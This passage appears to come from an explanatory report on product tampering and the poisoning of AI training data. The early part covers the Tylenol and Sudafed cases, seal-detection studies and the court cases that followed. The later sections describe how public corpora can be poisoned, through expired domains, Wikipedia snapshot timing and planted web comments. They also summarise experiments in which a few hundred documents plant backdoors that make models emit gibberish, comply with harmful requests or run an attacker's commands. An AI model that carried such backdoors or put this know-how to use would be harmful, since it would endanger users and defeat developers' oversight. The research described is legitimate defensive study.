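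Johnson & Johnson's own loss is easier to understand. Tylenol earned about a sixth of the company's profits, so investors who expected the brand to disappear could have lowered the share price by about a sixth. According to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982), executives had also expected Tylenol's share of the painkiller market to grow from 35% to more than 50% by 1986, and the share price before the murders may have reflected some of that expected growth.

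Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's stock-market losses far exceeded both its direct costs and the losses it shared with other makers of painkillers. Mitchell argued that a brand name works as a guarantee of quality. Customers pay more for a name they trust, and a company that lets them down loses that extra income. Among the later poisonings, only the 1986 Tylenol case brought significant stock-market losses. Mitchell's explanation was that the other poisoned brands had much less reputation to lose.

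It is unclear how much Johnson & Johnson spent to recover that trust. Maloney (1999), an economist who worked with Mitchell, says in the lecture notes *Brand Names* that the company spent about as much on a year of advertising after the murders as it lost in stock-market value. The Los Angeles Times reports that the recovery campaign cost more than $100 million, a small fraction of the $2.31 billion stock-market loss that Dowdell and colleagues calculated. The accounts agree only if Mitchell measured a far smaller loss or if the company's advertising went well beyond that campaign.

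### Who paid when the seals failed

On 4 February 1986 a woman bought a box of Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules at an A&P supermarket in Bronxville, New York. Three nights later her son opened it and gave two capsules to his girlfriend, Diane Elsroth, who had a headache. He noticed nothing unusual about the package, and all three of its seals looked intact. Elsroth died of cyanide poisoning, and the FBI concluded that only highly sophisticated methods could have detected the tampering.

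Nobody knew who the killer was, so Elsroth's estate sued the supermarket company and McNeil, Tylenol's manufacturer. The estate asked for $1 million in compensation, $500,000 for expenses and the family's financial losses, and $92 million in punitive damages. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, federal district judge Goettel (1988) applied New York law and dismissed every claim without a trial.

The estate argued that after the Chicago murders A&P should have kept Tylenol behind the counter. Judge Goettel answered that a poisoner could just as easily choose another painkiller, cereal or loose fruit, so such a duty would extend to almost everything in a supermarket. A shop might have a duty to deter tampering on its premises, but this poisoner had most likely taken the bottle away, altered it and put it back on the shelf, and Goettel could think of no practical way for a shop to prevent that.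 He also held that A&P had not sold a defective product in the legal sense, because neither manufacturing nor retailing had introduced the poison.

The case against McNeil rested mainly on strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The court had to weigh the design's usefulness against its danger, and the estate had to show that a safer design was feasible. McNeil knew from its own research that a skilled and determined person could get into the package without leaving any sign that an ordinary buyer would notice. Goettel nevertheless held that the package was not defective. In his view, the estate was demanding a tamper-proof package, which the FDA had said in 1982 was impossible. The estate offered no evidence to the contrary and did not describe any better package that McNeil could have used.

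McNeil's compliance with the FDA rule helped its defence but did not decide the case. Goettel treated compliance as relevant evidence that the design was reasonable, and noted that McNeil had used three of the features on the FDA's list. The companies had also argued that the federal rule barred such claims altogether, but Goettel did not decide that question. The estate pointed out that the rule called for visible evidence of tampering and this package had shown none. But the rule required only a package that could "reasonably be expected" to show it, so one undetected crime did not prove that McNeil had broken the rule.

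The estate had a better argument about the capsules, since McNeil could have dropped them and sold the medicine only as tablets or caplets. Goettel replied that manufacturers had no duty to design products that would frustrate criminals, and compared the case with lawsuits against makers of cheap handguns, which courts had repeatedly rejected. The FDA had known in 1982 that capsules were easier to tamper with, and had let them stay on sale in sealed packages. Goettel also thought that anyone skilled enough to defeat this package would have had little trouble poisoning a caplet. That is doubtful, since all the known deaths by then had involved capsules, but the estate could not prove that a different pill would have saved Elsroth.

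The estate's complaints about the warnings on the package also failed. McNeil had told customers not to use the product if a seal was broken. The estate said McNeil should also have told them how to open the glued carton so that torn fibres would show, and to inspect the capsules, which cyanide corrodes over time. Goettel held that neither instruction would have helped, because this package had no detectable sign of tampering and the cyanide had apparently not had time to cause visible damage. McNeil had no duty to warn people that criminals could tamper with capsules more easily than with tablets.

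Courts often justify strict liability by saying that manufacturers are best able to prevent defects and can spread the cost of injuries across all their customers through prices. Judge Goettel refused to extend this reasoning to murder by a stranger, because companies would then have to pay for crimes they could not control. He added that higher prices would be especially hard on elderly and infirm people with fixed incomes. The argument about prices is weak when applied to one case. Without the punitive damages, the estate was asking for $1.5 million, which is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 2 billion packages in the FDA's forecast. A more serious concern is that the same principle could extend liability to anything a criminal might poison.

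Under the decision, Elsroth's family bore the loss. It was one trial judge's reading of New York law, so courts elsewhere were free to disagree. Johnson & Johnson still had a strong reason to give up Tylenol capsules, because its shares fell by $5.50 in a week after the 1986 poisoning, according to the Los Angeles Times. Neither the FDA nor the court had required the change. Goettel attributed it to the need to restore customers' confidence.

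## Do people notice a broken seal?

The packaging rule depends on customers noticing the marks that tampering leaves. Students at Michigan State University's packaging school tested this several times between 1982 and 1991 and found that most people missed the damage on an unopened package even when they were looking for it. Diane Elsroth's death isn't evidence either way, because her package showed no visible damage.

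Sneden ran the first test soon after the Chicago murders, using 11 kinds of package. Three quarters of the participants failed to recognise a tampered package, and 30% failed to recognise an intact one. They answered on a five-point scale with "don't know" in the middle, so some of these failures may have been indecision. A later student, Lisa Hewartson, required a yes or no answer. Her participants were good at recognising intact packages but very poor at recognising tampered ones.

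### The 1991 experiment

Iwaszkiewicz (1991), in *An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, also asked people for their reasons, which lets us separate detection from lucky guesses. He recruited 96 adults, mostly around East Lansing, Michigan, and matched their ages to the US census. Each person examined three products with five seals in total. The ibuprofen bottle had a plastic shrink band outside and a foil membrane over its mouth. The sinus tablet box had a plastic overwrap and a blister pack inside. The juice bottle had a metal cap with a button in the centre that pops up when the vacuum is lost.

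Iwaszkiewicz had tampered with half of the packages, using household tools, and had repaired all but the juice bottles with tape or glue. Each participant saw each product once, either tampered or intact, so 48 people judged each seal in each condition. The order of the products varied between participants. Participants gave a verdict and a reason both before and after opening each package.

The table gives the number of people out of 48. "Spotted" means the person called a tampered seal tampered and pointed to the real damage. "False alarm" means the person called an intact seal tampered.

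| Seal | Spotted before opening | Spotted after opening | False alarms before opening | False alarms after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink band | 14 | 41 | 8 | 11 |
| Foil membrane | 12 | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| Plastic overwrap | 18 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| Blister pack | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Vacuum button | 29 | 40 | 2 | 4 |

Across all five seals, people spotted 31% of the tampering before opening and 54% after.

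The blister pack results show why participants' reasons matter. Before opening the packs, six people said the tampered one had been tampered with, but seven said the same of the intact one, so their suspicion did not distinguish the two. Four people judged the tampered pack unsafe because the printing on the tablets did not all face up, and four others gave the same fact as a reason to trust it. Many participants had inspected the foil backing, where earlier poisoners had broken in, but Iwaszkiewicz had gone through the clear plastic on the other side.

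Iwaszkiewicz had replaced the genuine foil membrane, which had "Safety Seal" printed on it, with plain kitchen foil. Nobody mentioned the missing words, although the bottle's label referred to a printed inner seal. Before opening, 32 people accepted the foil because it was stuck down all the way round with no breaks, not knowing that it should also have had printing on it.

Tampering with the shrink band was hard to notice mostly because the tape that held the cut together hardly showed against the bottle, though it was easy to see once the band was off. Before opening the bottle, people noticed tampering most often with the vacuum button, perhaps because they could press it as well as look at it. When they opened the bottle, they could also listen for the vacuum. But Iwaszkiewicz had not tried to restore the vacuum, and he thought a tamperer who did could make the button as useless as the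 blister pack. He warned against ranking the seals on these results, since a different method of tampering would change them.

On the ibuprofen bottle, only 25 of the 96 people noticed the message about the seals, and only 10 used it. On the juice bottle, where the message was printed around the button, 42 noticed it and 33 used it.

### Why ordinary buyers probably do worse

In a 1989 *Packaging* magazine survey cited by Iwaszkiewicz, 85% of respondents said they had checked packages for signs of tampering. The 85% could include people who had checked only once.

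The participants in the experiment had much more help than a shopper gets. Their questionnaire warned them that each package might or might not have been tampered with, and half the packages had been. The interviewer pointed out every seal. Participants spent an average of about 19 minutes on three products. Many threw the seal aside after opening a package, then picked it up and looked again because of the interviewer's questions. Iwaszkiewicz acknowledged that this probably raised the scores after opening. The 41 people who found the tape on the shrink band show that it can be seen by someone who examines a discarded band, but few people opening a package to treat a headache would do that. A real buyer has more reason than a volunteer to check the seal, but only if it occurs to them that the package might be poisoned.

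Shoppers also have good reason to ignore small defects, since after seeing a few crooked wrappers they learn, correctly, that these are almost always harmless. Suppose someone tampers with one package in a million, about four times the rate suggested by the eight poisoned bottles among the 31 million in the Tylenol recall. If the buyers of a million overwrapped boxes were as suspicious as Iwaszkiewicz's participants, they would reject about 290,000 intact boxes before opening them and still have less than an even chance of catching the poisoned one.

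### The Sudafed poisonings

In the Washington State poisonings of February 1991, the damage was far easier to see than most of Iwaszkiewicz's repairs. The packaging of Sudafed, a decongestant, met the federal standard. The FDA later listed what was wrong with the poisoned packages. The capsules were larger than genuine ones and had no company logo, "Sudafed" imprint or blue band around the join. They contained a yellowish powder instead of white granules. Somebody had cut the foil on the blister pack, and the pack's lot number did not match the box's.

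*Cyanide Poisonings Associated with Over-the-Counter Medication* (1991), a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, says investigators had so far found cyanide in four packages. The poisoner had compromised the physical seals on three of them. All four packages had mismatched numbers, so the mismatch may have been the only outward sign of tampering on the fourth. One of the two people who died, a 44-year-old man, took a capsule the day he bought the box and collapsed within two minutes.

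The third victim survived, but her case is weaker evidence about what buyers notice because her husband, Joseph Meling, fed her the capsule, according to the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Meling*. He stood to collect $700,000 in insurance if she died in an accident. The Seattle Times' *Husband Is Arrested In Sudafed Poisonings* (1992) reported that officials suspected the other packages were a diversion. The Spokesman-Review later reported that he was serving a life term for the two deaths and other crimes.

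Nobody knows how many shoppers picked up a poisoned box, saw something odd and put it back, so the case gives no detection rate. It does show that people can miss several obvious signs at once. Even the doctor who treated Meling's wife compared the lot numbers only after suspecting poison. Blood tests raised the alarm, and the manufacturer did not recall the capsules until a month after the first poisoning. It recalled them nationwide because it could not trace every shipment with the code on the victims' foil packs, according to the Roanoke Times' *2 Sudafed Users Die of Poison* (1991).

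### From a visible sign to a rejected package

For a seal to protect a buyer, the buyer has to check it, recognise the damage and then refuse to use the product. If *c* is the share of buyers who check, *r* the share of those who recognise the damage, and *a* the share of those who act on it, the share protected is

*P* = *c* × *r* × *a*

Iwaszkiewicz measured only *r*, under favourable conditions. For the unopened shrink band, *r* was 14 in 48, or 0.29. If one buyer in five checks the band, and nine in ten of those who see damage refuse the medicine, then *P* is 0.2 × 0.29 × 0.9, or about 5%. The 0.2 and 0.9 are guesses, but the calculation shows how a seal that works fairly well in a test can protect few buyers in a shop.

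Buyers can recognize a missing blue band as a sign of tampering only if they know that Sudafed capsules have one. They can check a lot number without remembering earlier purchases, by comparing the box with the blister pack, but they have to think of doing it. Software can check hashes automatically once a developer sets it up, but someone must still decide what to do about a mismatch.

A buyer who reports tampering can also protect other buyers. If eight tampered packages reach eight buyers, and each buyer has a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. That helps the others only if the buyer reports the package instead of quietly exchanging it, and if the warning reaches them before they take the medicine.

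### A standard based on detection

In 1994 the FDA acknowledged that its strategy rested on assumptions about how people buy and take medicines, and suggested testing packages on consumers. To pass, a design might have to give a person a certain probability of recognising tampering within a set time. If a product sold mainly to a particular group, such as elderly people, the test would use members of that group.

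A minimum detection rate would not have been enough by itself. A package that always looked suspicious would pass easily, because people would reject every one, including the intact ones. Iwaszkiewicz dealt with this by borrowing an index that W. J. Youden had devised for medical tests. It works out as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

*J* = *d* − *f*

A perfect seal scores 1, and a seal whose state people can only guess scores about 0. Before the packages were opened, the plastic overwrap had the second-best detection rate in the experiment, but it scored only 18/48 − 14/48, or 0.08. The blister pack scored −0.13.

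Only five commenters responded to the FDA's suggestion of performance standards, three in favour and two against. One supporter complained that the FDA had no objective way to judge whether a package gave evidence of tampering. The FDA decided against standards in its 1998 rule, arguing that its existing rule and guide were adequate, that flexibility encouraged manufacturers to innovate, and that measurable standards might rank the technologies prematurely. The concern about ranking was reasonable, because Iwaszkiewicz's results depended so much on his methods of tampering. But a standard could have required tests against several methods, and the FDA could have revised them as it revised its list of acceptable seals. The federal rule still sets no detection rate.

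The FDA relied instead on public education and the change of wording to "tamper-evident". It had already helped produce a brochure called "Buying Medicine?: Stop, Look, Look Again". But it refused to require bolder type for the statement about seals, because this might distract people from other warnings or frighten them away from useful medicines. One commenter wanted more specific instructions, such as telling customers to compare the lot numbers on the blister pack and the box. That was the only check that would have exposed all four of the packages in the CDC's report. The FDA declined that too, reasoning that people given too much information may miss the essential message.

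### Does protection breed carelessness?

In the dispute over capsules, the FDA and some of its critics both warned of complacency, but neither side had much evidence about shoppers. The closest evidence concerns child-resistant caps, which the US government required on aspirin and some other drugs from 1972.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that child-resistant caps had produced no significant fall in aspirin poisonings, and that the rate at which children swallowed painkillers had risen. He attributed this to parents, some of whom left the caps off because they were hard to open, while others left bottles within reach because they believed the caps were childproof. As parents became less careful with medicines in general, children also got into products without protective caps.

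Other studies found large benefits. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared data from before the requirement with data from two to three years later, and estimated that safety packaging had cut ingestions of baby aspirin by 45 to 55%. If ingestions were already falling before the requirement, this comparison would overstate the effect of the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, instead compared child deaths with a projection of what would have happened without the caps. According to Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*, he estimated a 45% reduction, or about 460 lives saved between 1974 and 1992. His estimate depends on the accuracy of the projection, but a later systematic review, cited in *Chasing red herrings*, also linked the caps to lower child mortality.

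Viscusi studied poisonings and Rodgers studied deaths, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A cap that delays a child may leave time to swallow only a few tablets, or give an adult time to step in. *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs* supports Viscusi's account of careless behaviour, citing research in which some adults left child-resistant packs open and within children's reach. On balance, carelessness seems to have reduced the benefit of the caps without cancelling it.

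Complacency could do more harm with tamper-evident seals than with child-resistant caps. A cap slows a child down even if the parent was distracted when closing it, but a seal only reveals tampering, so it doesn't protect a customer who has stopped looking. There is little sign that customers stopped looking in the years after the 1982 rule. In *Packaging* magazine's surveys, the share of people who said they had checked for tampering rose from 79% in 1987 to 85% in 1989, although some may have given the answer they thought they should.

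## How can a public corpus be poisoned, and how little does it take?

Someone can poison a public corpus without access to the maintainer's computers, because the maintainer collects the material from the web. Researchers described split-view and frontrunning poisoning in 2023, and maintainers have since made split-view poisoning harder. Openly publishing poisoned documents has looked like a more serious threat since 2025, when an experiment measured how few documents it takes to plant a backdoor.

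### Expired web addresses

Split-view poisoning works on corpora distributed as lists of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues studied ten such lists of images and found images on expired domains in every one. The share was larger in older lists, at 6.48% for PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% for LAION-400M, released in 2021. Even on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

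Some lapsed domains are cheap and host many images. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

Someone who buys an expired domain can poison only the copies of a dataset that people download after the purchase. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each one and logged the requests. Their server returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned no copies. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

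An attacker who buys a domain controls the image but not its caption, which stays fixed in the list. To test whether that was enough, the team trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to get a chosen picture classified as unsuitable for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The replaced images needed captions that suited the attack, but a budget of $1,000 covered enough of them.

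After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. These measures protect developers who use the hashes and turn the check on. But by the paper's 2024 revision, other maintainers had released three new datasets without hashes.

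### Edits timed to a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning depends on predicting when a snapshot will copy an article. Wikimedia takes a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, it took nearly a day and copied the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied.

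The earlier an attacker edits an article before a snapshot, the more time volunteers have to reverse the change, but an edit made too late may miss the snapshot. In 18 months of edit records, about a third of reversals took more than an hour. The researchers used these records to estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, but they made no edits themselves.

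The researchers called the 6.5% estimate conservative because it assumed unfavourable timing and only one attempt per article. But it left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which would surely hinder anyone vandalising hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. The 6.5% is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in a snapshot than as the share of articles one person could poison. The figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across 35 other languages. Smaller Wikipedias tended to be more exposed because their snapshots were more predictable, and models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

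How much of a training corpus this represents depends on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the data behind an earlier Olmo model through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller part of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, supplying only 0.067% of the documents according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Poisoning 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of the corpus, which is still more than 400,000 of its 9.7 billion documents.

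Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. The 2024 revision of the paper reports that Carlini's team had recommended defences to Wikipedia, but mentions no change to the snapshots.

### Poison published in the open

An attacker who puts poison on their own website doesn't need a lapsed lease or careful timing. The site can even show crawlers a different page from the one that people see. The difficulty is getting past the filters that discard nearly all of a raw crawl. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for a related tactic, in which the attacker posts in the public comment sections of other people's sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

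*P*(included) = *P*(the page takes comments) × *P*(text extraction keeps the comment) × *P*(the page passes the filters)

The team examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their stored copies, so nothing harmful appeared on the live web. Text extraction, the step that strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters came next. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall. The result is

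0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 poisoned pages to get 250 into the finished corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider posting that many feasible with automation.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Most of the failures are pages with no comment section, which an attacker could skip. But many sites may block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not show. The filters also came from a single corpus, Dolma 3, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter.

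The team also considered using advertisements to put text on someone else's page, but found that this would fail because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

### The 250-document experiment

The target of 250 comes from Anthropic's joint experiment, which used the SUDO trigger and is described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained 72 models from scratch. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Each model had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

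The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for balancing a model's size against its data, so larger models saw far more clean text. To separate the effect of more text from that of a larger model, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

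They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. Text was visibly degraded once perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a difference of more than twentyfold.

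The number of poisoned documents needed is nearly, but not exactly, constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's published results, 250 documents had about half as strong an effect on the smallest model as on the others. With 500, the effect was similar across all sizes.

Souly and colleagues suggest that as models grow, the extra clean text dilutes the poison but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects may offset each other. This can't be the full explanation, because when the team doubled the clean text but kept the model at 600 million parameters, the gibberish still began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. A more important reason may be that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response.

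The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, but an attacker who plants a few hundred documents in a large corpus would rarely have that problem.

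Finally, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This backdoor was more harmful because its trigger made the model answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. But developers usually choose fine-tuning data themselves or buy it from contractors, so this result is weaker evidence of what a stranger can do by publishing on the web.

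### Why a fixed number changes the threat

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in most of their experiments. On that assumption, if the share is *p* and the corpus has *N* tokens, the attacker needs *pN* tokens of poison, so larger corpora are safer. For the 260 billion tokens of the largest model in the 2025 experiment, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, it would be about 3.5 million documents.

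If the attacker instead needs a fixed number *n* of poisoned documents, the poisoned share *n*/*N* shrinks as the corpus grows, while the work stays the same. A larger corpus also includes more websites, which gives the attacker more places to put those documents. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them with a language model in minutes.

Needing only a fixed number of poisoned documents also makes the poison harder to find. Suppose a corpus of 9.7 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. Someone who read a million random documents would have about a 2.5% chance of finding any of them. Filters help, but they have to be very good. A filter that removed 90% of the poisoned documents would raise the number the attacker has to plant from 250 to 2,500, which is still not many.

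These calculations assume that the number stays constant well beyond the sizes tested. Olmo 3's training mix is more than 20 times as large as the largest corpus in the experiment, and many commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The 2026 pretraining experiments have not filled this gap because they used smaller models. Graf and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and another team at Anthropic and several universities tested models with up to 4 billion.

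The experiment also started with the poison already in the training data. Anthropic points out that getting it there is the harder part, and that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could always make that page longer. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter for unpredictable text might catch gibberish. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions. The backdoor that needs only 250 documents may therefore be one of the easiest attacks to filter out. Those documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the study by Graf and colleagues averaged 38 words, so 250 poisoned comments would probably achieve much less.

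### Does the number hold for other behaviours?

Gibberish is easy to teach and does limited harm. Later experiments suggest that the number varies widely with the behaviour the attacker wants.

Two fine-tuning studies support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor that made models reply "Sure" to harmful requests containing a trigger. This reply became almost universal as the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50. Results were similar for models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The models went on to give harmful content only 60–80% of the time.

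*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour, in which a model secretly sends an instruction to another program. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data made little difference, since the attack could fail even when almost half the data was poisoned. However, the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weak test of what would happen in a corpus of billions. The clean data also helped to hide the backdoor. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, most of the backdoored models sent the instruction only when the trigger was present.

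In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), an Anthropic and university team, produced the most serious behaviour yet planted through pretraining. They trained models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. A trigger made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine. The trigger was either a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request.

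The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. Allowing 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who can wait, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is. In a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

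The team also tried the rare trigger with only 2,500 poisoned documents. With 32 attempts per prompt, as before, the agent ran the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a slightly lower success rate. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment. Roughly the same amount of poison thus produced a dependable gibberish backdoor but a barely detectable command backdoor.

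| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage and model size | Amount of poison and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 documents failed; 250 worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | Pretraining, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 documents worked well with an ordinary trigger; 2,500 had a faint effect with a rare one |
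| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Agreeing to harmful requests | Fine-tuning, 1 and 8 billion parameters | 20 to 50 examples |
| *SilentCall* | A hidden instruction to another program | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | 750 to 1,000 examples |

*Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tested another fine-tuning attack, reports that mixing in clean examples can weaken the poison if the developer has enough trusted data. That condition is hard to meet with text from the open web.

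An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, rather than plant a backdoor, does seem to need a share of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a given share of corrupted text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share, the relative increase approximately followed

Δ(*ε*) ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

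where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts that *a* will be 2. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is nearly flat, so a small push in the wrong direction costs very little. With *a* = 2, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both *C* and *a* increased with model size, but the damage still depended on the share. A few hundred documents would therefore do almost nothing to the general quality of a model trained on a large corpus. They can plant a backdoor because it affects only the rare inputs that contain the trigger.

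### Does later training remove the poison?

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. In post-training, they fine-tune it on good answers, train it to prefer some answers to others, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Someone who can only publish on the web normally can't influence post-training, so it might remove the poison's effects. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they did continue Pythia's pretraining on clean text. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

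Zhang and colleagues had tested whether poisoning survives post-training a year earlier, on models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus in four ways, then fine-tuned the models and trained them on preferences. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat private instructions, and the third, which had no trigger, made it favour one product over another or repeat a false fact to anyone who asked.

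The gibberish attack lasted even when the poison was only 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens. A tenth of that amount had no clear effect. This is roughly consistent with the 2025 experiment, in which about 170,000 tokens of poison failed and 420,000 succeeded.

The fourth attack was meant to make models give harmful answers, but safety training stopped it. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced broken text, but they were no more likely than clean models to give unsafe answers. This is reassuring, though the researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. Hubinger and colleagues found earlier that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor, but they planted it by fine-tuning the model directly, which is much easier than poisoning its pretraining data.

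In the agent experiment, post-training made the backdoor more effective. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command on 30% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. After fine-tuning, the figure was 92%, and it hardly changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean training taught it that format, which let it act on what it had learned from the poison. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining would have underestimated the danger. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the backdoor either, because poisoned and clean models scored almost the same.

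*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, found that clean fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in agents that write software. Reinforcement learning could then preserve what remained of them, and in some settings strengthened it.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are harder to clean. In the agent experiment, the ordinary trigger still worked after all post-training 13% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they used poison to make models prefer one company to another, such as Citroën to Renault. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison shifted the preferences of both their smallest and largest models by about 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 2.6 points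 in the largest (1.3 billion).

The two experiments differ in many ways, but the trigger may explain much of the contrast in their results. A preference without a trigger affects every relevant answer, so ordinary fine-tuning can change it. Fine-tuning examples seldom contain an attacker's trigger, so fine-tuning may not change the response to it. If so, clean training protects least against attacks that use a trigger, which are also the hardest to notice.

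Nobody has published a test of this on a model of commercial size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers run one by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and checking which still work at the end.

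## Has anyone poisoned public data outside the laboratory?

Several groups have published material meant to corrupt AI models, and researchers have found some of it in Common Crawl. The evidence that any of it changed a trained model is much weaker.

False text can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through a web search the chatbot runs while answering. Only the first route is poisoning as defined here. A company can immediately block a bad website from live search, but a model that has learned from the site may need retraining.

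People often use the term "data poisoning" more loosely. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Microsoft shut Tay down in 2016, 16 hours after its launch, because trolls had got it to post offensive tweets. But the trolls were talking to Tay directly and had not planted anything in a public corpus.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that spread pro-Kremlin propaganda in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a count of more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024, yet The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

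One explanation for publishing so many articles for so few readers is that they are meant for AI models. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, thinks the articles are probably flooding training data, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". This is a reasonable inference about motive, but it doesn't show that the tactic works.

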